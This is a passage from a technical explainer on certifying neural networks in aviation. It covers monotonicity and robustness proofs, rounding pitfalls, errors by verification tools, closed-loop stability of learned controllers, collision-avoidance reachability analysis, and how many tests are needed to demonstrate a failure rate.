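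Three of the inputs are linked by a nonlinear equation, in which the distance to the planned route equals the distance to the starting point times the sine of another angle. Marabou accepts only linear conditions, so the team fixed that angle in each analysis. The study's proofs therefore need more caution than its refutations, because a violation at one angle is enough to refute a property, while a proof covers only the angle analysed.

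### Monotonicity in practice

The same equation also complicates monotonicity requirements. The distance to the starting point cannot increase while the distance to the route and the angle stay fixed, so requiring monotonicity in that input alone would compare a real situation with an impossible one. Engineers should therefore check that an input can change independently before they require the output to be monotone in it.

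They also need to check that the relation really is monotone. In the 2026 competition, four tools refuted all 50 properties in the "monotonic ACAS Xu" benchmark. The competition report doesn't describe the properties, so the result may be weak evidence about safety. A closer aircraft isn't always more dangerous. If it is far above the controlled aircraft, it may be too close horizontally to descend into that aircraft's path in time, whereas one that starts further away could.

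Bearing wear is a better candidate for a monotonicity requirement. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a joint study with Collins Aerospace, published in April 2023, of a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground. Stronger vibration, or any other growing sign of damage, should never lengthen the predicted life. The study used formal methods to check stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and Cofer's outline of the study lists monotonicity among the properties. EASA concluded that formal methods can serve some of its certification objectives, but that the tools must first handle larger networks.

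Collins contributed this application to the competition. For the company's monotonicity problems, a script picks a point from the test data, shifts some inputs by 5 to 20 per cent in a consistent direction and requires the output to move in the expected direction. Since the starting point is fixed, its output is a known number, and the requirement becomes an ordinary output bound. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in 2026, including those on robustness and on expected ranges. The results do not show how the network behaves between the chosen points.

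Proving monotonicity for a whole region is harder because neither point is fixed. The tool has to analyze two copies of the network at once, with inputs that differ only in the variable of interest, and search for a pair in which the output moves the wrong way. Until 2026 the competition's specification language could not describe two runs of the same network, so researchers had to build the comparison into the network itself. This can work well. The winning tool proved all 194 properties of a set of networks for databases and video streaming, including some that require a larger output for a larger input.

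A yes-or-no verdict isn't very informative when a network is monotone almost everywhere. Vidot and colleagues' method instead calculates lower and upper limits on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails. They applied it to a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance after landing. A brake in worse condition should never shorten the estimate, or a crew might accept a runway that is too short. The method also handles discrete inputs, such as the condition of a brake, for which a slope has no meaning.

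The small network illustrates these limits. Its slope in x₁ is wrong wherever x₁ is smaller than x₂, which is half of the square of possible inputs. If an engineer divides the square into 16 equal cells, the slope is wrong throughout six, right throughout six, and mixed in the four that the diagonal crosses. The share of the square with the wrong slope therefore lies between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent. With 100 cells, it lies between 45 and 55 per cent. This share is not a failure rate, because aircraft may spend most of their time in a small part of the input space.

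### Building monotonicity in

Developers can avoid the search by choosing a network that cannot violate the property. To check a network, they multiply the weights along every path from an input to the output. If no product is negative, the output can't fall when that input rises, because the ReLU never falls as its own input rises. Likewise, if no product is positive, the output can't rise. In the small network, the products for x₂ are −2 and −1, so y can't rise when x₂ rises. The products for x₁ are 2 and −1, which have different signs, so developers can't use this rule to determine whether y is monotonic in x₁.

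The simplest design keeps every weight at zero or above throughout training. This restricts the network more than monotonicity requires, because ReLU networks with such weights can only produce curves that bend upwards. Braking force rises with pedal pressure but levels off when the tyres reach their limit of grip. Suppose the true curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as pressure goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 until pressure reaches 2. A curve that bends upwards can't exceed the average of its two end values at the midpoint. The true midpoint value is 1 and the true end values average 0.5, so the network must be wrong by at least 0.25 somewhere, however many nodes it has.

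More flexible designs avoid this drawback. One such design takes several groups of linear functions with no negative slopes, finds the smallest value in each group and outputs the largest of these. With enough functions, it can approximate any continuous monotone curve as closely as developers want. The competition includes networks with this layered structure, but without the restriction on slopes, because researchers have found fast methods for verifying them.

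A monotone network cannot avoid error if the true relation is not monotone. If the correct output falls by D as the input rises from one point to another, a network whose output never falls must be wrong by at least D/2 at one of the two points. For the small network with x₂ = 1, y falls from −1 to −2 as x₁ rises from 0 to 1, so any version whose output never falls as x₁ rises must differ from it by at least 0.5 at x₁ = 0 or x₁ = 1.

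Checking monotonicity after training does not reduce accuracy if the network passes. If it fails, developers can retrain it with a loss function that penalizes slopes with the wrong sign. This may reduce accuracy and does not guarantee monotonicity between the training points, so they have to repeat the check. If physics guarantees that a relation is monotone and there are few inputs, building monotonicity into the network is usually better. Checking is more useful when developers suspect exceptions, because the counterexamples show where they occur.

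### Where a proof can mislead

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the computer on the aircraft rounds every result. Suppose a network calculates

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to a positive input x and then subtracts it to get the output y. In exact arithmetic, y equals x, so a tool can prove that y is at least 1 whenever x is. But 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent 16,777,217, so for x = 1 the computer rounds the sum to 16,777,216 and outputs 0. Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but smaller rounding errors can still determine whether an output very close to its limit stays within it.

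Ladner and colleagues addressed this in the rules for the 2026 competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. Under the new rules, the input of a counterexample must satisfy its conditions exactly. If its output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the counterexample against tools that claimed a proof. They acknowledge that no rule can settle these borderline cases for every computer.

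Developers can leave a margin for rounding error when they prove an output bound. If the nosewheel limit is 3.4 degrees, they can prove a bound of 3.3 and show separately that rounding error never adds more than 0.1. They should prove the bound for the weights that the aircraft will actually carry, after any pruning or rounding. A margin doesn't work for monotonicity, because two almost equal inputs may give outputs that differ only by rounding error. However, a network with no negative weights stays monotone on the real hardware if the computer always adds the terms in the same order, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers.

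The verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or invalid counterexample in the main part, including the winner, which gave one. One tool had 955 such errors, largely because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Another reports some properties as proved after only sampling and optimising, and its developer calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound.

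The competition can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers know the answer in advance. On one set of image networks, one tool reported proving all 200 properties, while the next best proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with an easily found counterexample, so the competition could not show whether those results were correct. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs would matter even more for certification. An AI coding assistant wrote most of the runner-up tool over two months, and that tool made no known errors.

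Even a correct proof may concern the wrong property. The Boeing network takes distances scaled to between 0 and 1. If an engineer enters a region in metres, such as "at least 2,000", it contains no valid inputs, and the tool will prove any output bound because no input can violate it. Engineers can guard against this by having the tool produce an example input from the region, or by checking that it can refute an obviously false bound.

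More often, the property is sensible but covers only part of the hazard. The ten ACAS Xu properties describe what the network should advise at one moment, so proving them does not by itself show that the aircraft stay apart over time. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) also includes the aircraft's motion for five of the 45 networks, and proves the encounter safe in every scenario it considers.

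## Stability under small input changes and in a control loop

When control engineers study a network together with the aircraft it steers, they look for stability. Certification documents also use "stability" for two properties of the network alone.

### Three meanings of one word

- Training stability means that similar data and training procedures produce similar networks. EASA's objective LM-11 requires an analysis of it.
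- Local robustness means that a small change in the input moves the output only a little. Objective LM-12 requires applicants to verify it throughout the operating envelope, and IMP-09 repeats this for the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware.
- Closed-loop stability means that the aircraft, steered by the network, returns to its intended state or stays near it. EASA's glossary has two entries under "stability", and neither covers this meaning.

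EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023), a set of slides for industry, lists the task of aligning definitions from the agency's guidance, its earlier reports with the company Daedalean, and the standard ISO/IEC 24029.

To examine training stability, developers might train the taxiway network ten times with different random starting weights and compare the ten estimates for each photograph. Other variations EASA mentions are replaced data points, added noise, wrong labels and changes to the optimisation method. If two versions have the same average error but differ by three metres on photographs of wet paint at night, the training data evidently do not constrain the estimate enough in those conditions. Retraining the frozen network on fleet data could then change its estimates there, even if the average error stays the same.

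A stable training procedure does not guarantee local robustness. It could produce the same network every time, and that network could still give very different outputs for two nearly identical photographs.

### How far the output may move

EASA defines the stability of a model f by a formula:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here δ is the input radius and ε the permitted change in the output. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, so for any ε some δ satisfies the formula, though it may be too small to be useful. The criterion therefore rules out no ReLU network until developers set both numbers. EASA wants them to define acceptable levels when they plan the training (objective LM-02).

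A Lipschitz constant links the two numbers. It is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

If developers know the Lipschitz constant L, a radius of ε/L is safe everywhere. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of research, notes that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has such a constant, but that nobody knows its value after ordinary training. Calculating it exactly is NP-hard, according to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), meaning that no known method can do it efficiently for all networks. Developers usually find a constant for each layer and multiply them instead.

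The two-node network from the previous section shows what this costs:

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Suppose each input may change by up to δ. The sum in each hidden node then changes by at most 2δ, and the ReLU never enlarges a change. The output layer multiplies the nodes by 2 and −1, so y moves by at most 2 × 2δ + 2δ = 6δ. But y equals x₁ − 3x₂ where x₁ is larger, and −x₁ − x₂ where it is smaller, so the true limits are 4δ and 2δ. If the output may move by 0.1, the three constants give these radii:

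| Constant | Value | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' constants | 6 | 0.017 |
| Exact, all inputs from 0 to 1 | 4 | 0.025 |
| Exact, only where x₁ is at least 0.1 below x₂ | 2 | 0.05 |

The overestimate grows with every layer, and a Lipschitz constant for the whole input space may also be much larger than the one near a given input. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) calculates constants for limited regions. In one experiment, its guaranteed radii were on average 6.14 times those from a trivial bound. The estimates also matched how often attacks on the networks succeeded.

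For a network that chooses between labels, the Lipschitz constant applies to the scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that the label itself can't have one, because it jumps from one value to another. If the best score exceeds the runner-up by 3, and the difference between them changes by at most 6 per unit of change in the input, no input change smaller than 3/6 = 0.5 can alter the choice.

This creates a difficulty for objective LM-12. Any network that sometimes advises left and sometimes right must switch somewhere, and near the switch an arbitrarily small input change alters the advice. The advice therefore cannot be locally robust over the whole envelope. A workable criterion would permit switches only where both answers are safe. Switching between "clear of conflict" and a weak turn may be harmless, but the Boeing network's switch from a strong left turn to a right turn was a warning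 sign.

### Choosing the radius

EASA says the perturbation should represent the operating envelope, and gives sensor noise as an example. Suppose one input is a distance, measured by a sensor whose noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 metres. A perturbation radius of 30 metres covers 99.73 per cent of readings, but at one reading per second, about ten an hour still fall outside it. A radius of 50 metres reduces this to about one in 480 hours. Real sensors often produce more large errors than a Gaussian curve predicts, so developers need to measure the noise before relying on such figures.

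The permitted output change is the error limit minus the largest error on clean inputs. If the runway network is allowed an error of up to 7.2 metres, and developers have shown that its error on clean inputs never exceeds 6 metres, noise may change the output by at most 1.2 metres.

Researchers often measure the change to an image by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For the same level of noise, this length grows with the number of pixel values. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels out of 255 has a typical length of 0.09 in the runway network's 128 pixels, but about 3 in a colour photograph with 150,000 values. A radius copied from a study of small images can therefore be far too short for a large one.

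### Certified robustness for large networks

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) sorts methods that guarantee robustness into three families: relaxation (used by the verification tools in the previous section), Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing. It reports that the last two currently give the best results for changes measured by Euclidean length.

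In randomised smoothing, a computer adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If the network gives that label with probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, no change shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this limit is about 1.16. The method works for networks of any size, but it requires running the network many times per image. Because p can only be estimated from these samples, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

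Designers of Lipschitz networks instead build every layer so that it cannot enlarge a change in its input. One way is to use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The product of the layers' constants is then 1, and a single run of the network yields the guaranteed radius. Until recently this worked well only for fairly small networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report networks with one to two billion parameters for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change within the radius alters the label. At a radius of 1, the certified accuracy of these networks was up to 8 per cent higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models.

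*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* applies the approach to DeepLabV3, a network that labels every pixel of an image. Per-pixel labels are closer to what a car or aircraft needs than a single label for the whole image.

These networks are large enough for real tasks, but the radius is still small. A change of length 1, spread evenly over 150,000 values, alters each by about two thirds of a grey level, which is a third of the noise in the example above. A network may well handle that noise, because random noise seldom points in the most harmful direction, but the guarantee does not cover it.

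If developers require stability over too large a radius, the detector can miss real objects. Suppose a distant aircraft fills four pixels of a greyscale image, each 0.2 darker than the sky. The Euclidean distance between the images with and without the aircraft is then √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4. A detector guaranteed to report "empty sky" for every image within 0.5 of the empty one will therefore miss that aircraft.

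### Fog, glare and dirty lenses

Critics of local robustness object that the disturbances that matter in service are not small. Raising every value in the photograph by a tenth is a change of length 39, though a person would barely notice it. Fog and glare also change most of the pixels. A radius large enough to include these changes would also include images in which someone has erased an aircraft.

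EASA avoids part of the problem by separating the requirements. LM-12 covers fluctuations such as sensor noise, while LM-13 and IMP-10 require separate tests in adverse conditions, including fog and snow. A proof of local robustness is not evidence of how the network performs in such weather, so it can't replace those tests.

Another reply is to change the shape of the region. A simple model of fog mixes the image x with a uniform grey w:

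x′ = (1 − t)·x + t·w

If t runs from 0 to 0.3, the region is a line, and a verification tool needs to vary only one number instead of 150,000. It can then check fog images that lie far outside any radius it could feasibly verify. The result depends on how well the model matches real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones. Engineers could let the mixture depend on distance, or use a network that generates scenes, as researchers did for the taxiing controller. Dirt on a lens is harder to handle this way because it may cover the pixels that show the marking, and then no network can recover the position from that image.

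Local robustness is still useful, even though the objection is right about weather. Every camera is noisy, and a network whose estimate jumps from frame to frame will disturb the controller even on a clear day.

### A gain range for the network

Let x(k) be an aircraft's distance from the centreline at step k. Without correction this distance would grow by 20 per cent per step. The network subtracts a correction of g·x(k), where g is its gain:

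x(k+1) = (1.2 − g)·x(k)

The distance shrinks exactly when 1.2 − g lies between −1 and 1, so g must lie between 0.2 and 2.2. The table shows what happens to an aircraft that starts 8 metres to the right.

| Gain g | Factor per step | Position after five steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 12.9 m right | Drifts away |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 m right | Approaches smoothly |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | Reaches the line in one step |
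| 1.9 | −0.7 | 1.3 m left | Crosses the line each step, in shrinking swings |
| 2.3 | −1.1 | 12.9 m left | Swings ever wider |

A real network's gain varies with its input, so engineers can't just multiply by a fixed factor. The Russian mathematician Lyapunov developed a method in the 1890s that avoids this problem. It uses a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If engineers can find such a function, they can show that the system is stable without following individual paths.

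In this example, V(x) = x² works. Each step multiplies V by (1.2 − g)². If the gain g stays between 0.5 and 1.9, that factor is at most 0.49, so the distance shrinks by at least 30 per cent per step, even if the gain changes at every step. The criterion is therefore that the network's gain must stay in this range over the whole envelope. When x is to the right of the line, the correction must lie between 0.5x and 1.9x, and when x is to the left, the limits swap. Verification tools can check these linear output bounds.

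Both limits are zero exactly on the centreline, so the network would have to output exactly zero there, which a trained network will hardly ever do. If its correction may also be off by up to 0.1 metres, each step leaves at most 0.7 times the old distance plus 0.1 metres. The aircraft then settles within 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33 metres, of the line. That is close enough for most purposes, but the criterion should state the distance.

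Neither closed-loop stability nor local robustness guarantees the other. With g = 0.1, the network has a very small Lipschitz constant, but the aircraft leaves the taxiway. A network whose gain jumps between 0.5 and 1.9 violates any strict limit on local robustness, yet the aircraft settles.

The gain range also depends on the rest of the system. If the correction arrives one step late, the equation becomes x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) − g·x(k−1), and a constant gain must now lie between 0.2 and 1. A network with a gain of 1.5 would pass with a fast camera and fail with a slow one, so developers have to specify the delay before they state the range.

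Corrections are limited in size too. If the steering can move the aircraft by at most 1 metre per step, the largest correction just cancels the drift at 5 metres from the line. The aircraft comes back from 4 metres but not from 6. The region of attraction, the set of starting points from which the system returns to its target, is everything within 5 metres of the line.

### Controllers with a stability proof

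With several state variables, people can seldom guess V, so researchers train a second network to represent it. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) states that most learning-based controllers lack formal stability guarantees. Training alone can't guarantee stability, because the data contain only samples and V must also decrease at every point between them, so a solver searches for violations. Engineers also look for a limit c such that V decreases wherever V is below c. A system that starts in that set can never leave it, whereas it might leave an arbitrary region even while V is decreasing.

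*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for a system with three state variables, an iron ball held in the air by an electromagnet. The solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions over a stated region. Such solvers allow a small numerical tolerance, which makes the conditions hard to verify close to the target, where V barely decreases. The study therefore checked a small neighbourhood of the target separately, using a linear approximation in which deviations die out.

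The 2026 verification competition included a somewhat harder task, a controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Ladner and colleagues write that each problem covers a ring of states with V between two values, where the tool must certify stability. To make the problem tractable for the tools, the benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies only to the approximation, and extending it to the drone would require a bound on the difference between the two. Verified controllers of this kind remain small, and an airliner's flight controls have many more states and operating conditions.

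### Collisions that checks of single decisions missed

Collision avoidance has no single target state to settle in, so engineers analyze reachability, meaning whether any permitted encounter can lead to a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, answered this question for the 45 prototype networks on which researchers had already proved many properties of single decisions.

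The setup makes the task easy for the networks. The other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the controlled aircraft obeys every turn command at once. A collision here means that the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

The analysis runs backwards in time:

1. Divide all collision states into small cells, about 1.27 million in the first attempt.
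2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on the grid points. Keep only the states in which a network really gives the command that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which makes the cell safe, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which means that a collision can develop from a normal start.

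The search usually found a collision in under a minute. Rounding could have caused a false alarm, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the controlled aircraft was slow and began its turn too late. In another, it was already moving clear of the other aircraft's path when the network turned it back.

In a third encounter, lasting 159 seconds, the advice flipped from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the other aircraft was directly behind, where the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The situation had hardly changed, but the network's input had moved from one end of its range to the other. A test of local robustness would treat these inputs as far apart and never compare them. Developers can avoid this jump by feeding the network the sine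 and cosine of the angle instead.

Random simulation finds such cases much less reliably. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation was closing during the encounter, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. In those closing encounters, no simulated collision involved a controlled aircraft faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964 feet per second. Bak and Tran drew the random encounters evenly from the whole range of speeds and angles, so the counts are not accident rates.

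The analysis did find safe conditions. No path leads to a collision state if the controlled aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 590 to 710 knots), but few unmanned aircraft fly that fast. The proof also covers only the system with rounding, so the aircraft would have to use the rounding step too. It checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

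These findings do not show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe, since the networks were an early attempt to compress its tables. The backward search suits such controllers well because it only has to run the networks, whatever their size. However, it needs a small number of inputs, so it would not work for images.

### A network that learned in flight

NASA faced a harder stability problem with a modified F-15 fighter, because the network's weights changed during flight. NASA wanted to keep a damaged aircraft controllable. Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* describes an earlier version, in which a learning network estimated the aircraft's aerodynamic characteristics. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that in 2006 a network learned in real time while the flight control system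 imposed failures on the aircraft.

A conventional controller provided most of the control. It compared the aircraft's response with that of an ideal aircraft, and the network added corrections when the two differed. The network was tiny, essentially a weighted sum for each axis, with seven weights for pitch.

*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) cites a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded while the network learns. The proof doesn't show that the error shrinks to zero, and the bound may be wider than the airframe can withstand. It also doesn't cover a fault in the single computer that ran the learning rule. NASA therefore added practical limits. The network ignored errors up to 120 per cent of those seen in simulated flight without failures, and each weight had a maximum size. If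 a command kept moving in one direction too fast, a limiter held it back and stopped the learning. If that continued, the conventional controller took over. In a simulated fault that drove the pitch command to its extreme, the limiter kept the load to about 2.3 g, compared with 10.5 g under simple limits on the aircraft's motion.

To test the learning, engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, the small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the angle of attack. They then measured the gain margin, the amount the control loop's gain can change before the aircraft becomes unstable. In the centreline example, a gain of 0.5 could fall by 60 per cent before it reached 0.2. The table converts the flight measurements in Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* from decibels into the loss of gain that the aircraft could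 tolerate.

| Canard setting (more negative is less stable) | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not flown |

Learning clearly helped, but the weights did not settle, especially after large failures. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at −1.5, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the ideal response more closely, but the loop's gain kept rising, which reduced the margin against too much gain. The network had no measurement of that margin and would have reacted only once oscillations began. Bosworth calculated most of the margins with the weights held at their average values, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary, so those figures do not account for the continuing changes in the weights.

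*Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) proposes a monitor that uses several Lyapunov-like functions to detect when learning starts to diverge. However, it presents stability only as a heuristic measure of reliability.

EASA's 2024 guidance rules out learning in service and requires applicants to confirm that their system cannot do it. A draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, which Boeing used to train its collision-avoidance network. If developers freeze the network after such training, they can apply Lyapunov or reachability analysis to a fixed controller.

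## Setting a failure rate and testing whether it is met

Nobody can yet prove that a network processing runway camera images always keeps its error below 7.2 metres, so its developers have to set a tolerable rate for larger errors and collect enough test data to show that the network meets it.

### What the requirement has to specify

To test a failure requirement, a tester needs to know the conditions, the failure mode, the unit, the rate and the confidence. "The network fails less than once in a million" gives only the rate. A usable requirement for the runway network might be that on night landings within the operating envelope, the crosstrack error exceeds 7.2 metres for longer than half a second in fewer than one landing in 100,000, at 95 per cent confidence.

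The right unit for a failure rate depends on how people use the system. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends a rate per hour for a system that controls a process continuously, and a probability per demand for one that acts only when needed, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. For flight controls it suggests a rate per flight, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing.

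Engineers often have to convert between units. If a network processes K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(K·t) ≈ K·t·p

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that handles ten inputs per second and whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. This allows failure on at most about one input in 360 trillion.

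Failure modes need separate rates when their consequences differ. In a challenge that Siemens Mobility set for researchers, the inputs can represent traffic lights. Mistaking red for green is dangerous, while mistaking green for red mostly causes delay. Only pictures of red lights can test for the dangerous mistake, so a large test set with few red lights provides little evidence of how often it happens.

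The tolerable failure rate comes from the hazard analysis and, ultimately, from what society accepts. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists several principles in use. British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and an American medical device must be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For autonomous systems, the paper describes human performance as the most promising reference.

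### How many failure-free tests are enough

If a network fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, a network that fails at the tolerable rate or worse must have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is about 3/p. If the developers plan to accept one failure, they need about 4.74/p tests, because the chance of at most one failure in n tests is (1 + x)e⁻ˣ, where x = n·p. This chance falls to 5 per cent at x = 4.74.

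| Rate to be shown | Tests with no failure | Tests with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.74 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.74 billion |

The developers have to decide how many failures to allow before they start testing. Suppose they plan 2,995 tests with no failures allowed, see one failure and then extend the series to 4,740 tests with one allowed. A network with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can now pass with either no failures in the first 2,995 tests or one in 4,740, so its chance of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

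The 95 per cent means that a network that fails more often than the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of being accepted. It is not the probability that an accepted network is good. The procedure also rejects many good networks. A network that fails on average once in 3,000 demands fails only a third as often as a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, yet it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. To pass 95 per cent of the time, it would have to fail no more than about once in 58,000 demands. A longer series that tolerates a few failures can reject fewer good networks, but it costs more.

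When a network fails the test, its developers will want to retrain it. Retraining can change every weight, so the earlier successes belong to a different network and the count of successful tests restarts at zero. Littlewood and Strigini argue similarly that a bad fix to conventional software can add a new fault of any size, and that only a long run without failures can restore confidence.

### Three million frames are 28 hours of film

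Developers can collect three million images in about 28 hours with a camera recording 30 frames per second. Even if the network handles every frame correctly, the table's failure rate of less than one in a million may not apply.

A failure rate of one in a million frames would be a modest achievement, since at 30 frames per second it means one failure every 9.3 hours. Three million frames without a failure would not demonstrate even that rate, because the frames are not independent tests. Consecutive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, and the light, the paint and the dirt on the lens stay almost the same for minutes. If the film consists of 167 taxi runs of ten minutes each, and conditions vary mainly between runs, the number of independent tests is closer to 167 than to three million. At 95 per cent confidence, 167 runs without a failure show only that the network fails on fewer than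 about one run in 56.

The right figure usually lies between these extremes, and engineers can estimate it by measuring how long errors stay correlated. Suppose the correlation between the errors in two frames falls by 1 per cent with each frame that separates them. For estimating an average error, n frames are then equivalent to about n/199 independent ones, so three million are equivalent to about 15,000. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, measured how long errors stayed correlated in a landing system built by the Swiss company Daedalean. The correction works for averages but is less reliable for rare failures, which may come from a single condition that lasts for a whole flight.

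The Daedalean system also flew 18 approaches in Florida in March 2021, some of them deliberately difficult. Balduzzi and colleagues report that it performed well and that they understood the failures. Flights like these can reveal problems that no dataset contains, but they can't establish a low failure rate. Even 18 flawless approaches would have shown only that the system fails on fewer than about 15 per cent of approaches.

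### The limit that testing runs into

In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated how long it would take to test one of the strictest requirements, a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in ten hours. A system with that failure rate would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years.

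They also examined whether developers could test a program, repair it and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, repairing six bugs reduced a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures turn up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and repairing it reduces the failure probability by less.

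Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence. For an assessor who knows nothing beforehand, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. Littlewood and Strigini still consider 10⁻⁹ per hour a reasonable requirement, even though nobody can test for it, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it leaves a chance of about one in ten that the failure happens at least once.

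A large fleet collects hours faster. A million cars driving an hour a day would accumulate three billion hours in about eight years. But during those years the public would be exposed to the risk that the tests were supposed to rule out, and the manufacturer could not update the network.

Another suggestion is to combine several mediocre systems. If two networks each failed once in 10,000 images and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same image only once in 100 million. Littlewood and Strigini explain that failures are seldom independent because some inputs are hard for every system. Suppose 1 per cent of images are hard, and each network fails independently on 1 per cent of those and on no others. Each still fails once in 10,000 images, but both fail together once in a million, 100 times as often as they would if all their failures were independent. Measuring the overlap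 directly would again take an enormous number of tests.

The limit is most serious for a network whose requirement comes directly from a catastrophic failure condition. For a requirement of at most 1 failure in 10,000 landings, 30,000 independent tests are expensive but possible. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but also acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

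### Counting evidence from before the tests

Assessors usually have some evidence about a network before testing it, such as proofs of local robustness, a careful review of the data and good results from earlier versions. A Bayesian calculation can include this evidence, but it normally needs a prior distribution that gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify one in such detail. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only part of a prior, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000", and the method finds the worst distribution consistent with that statement.

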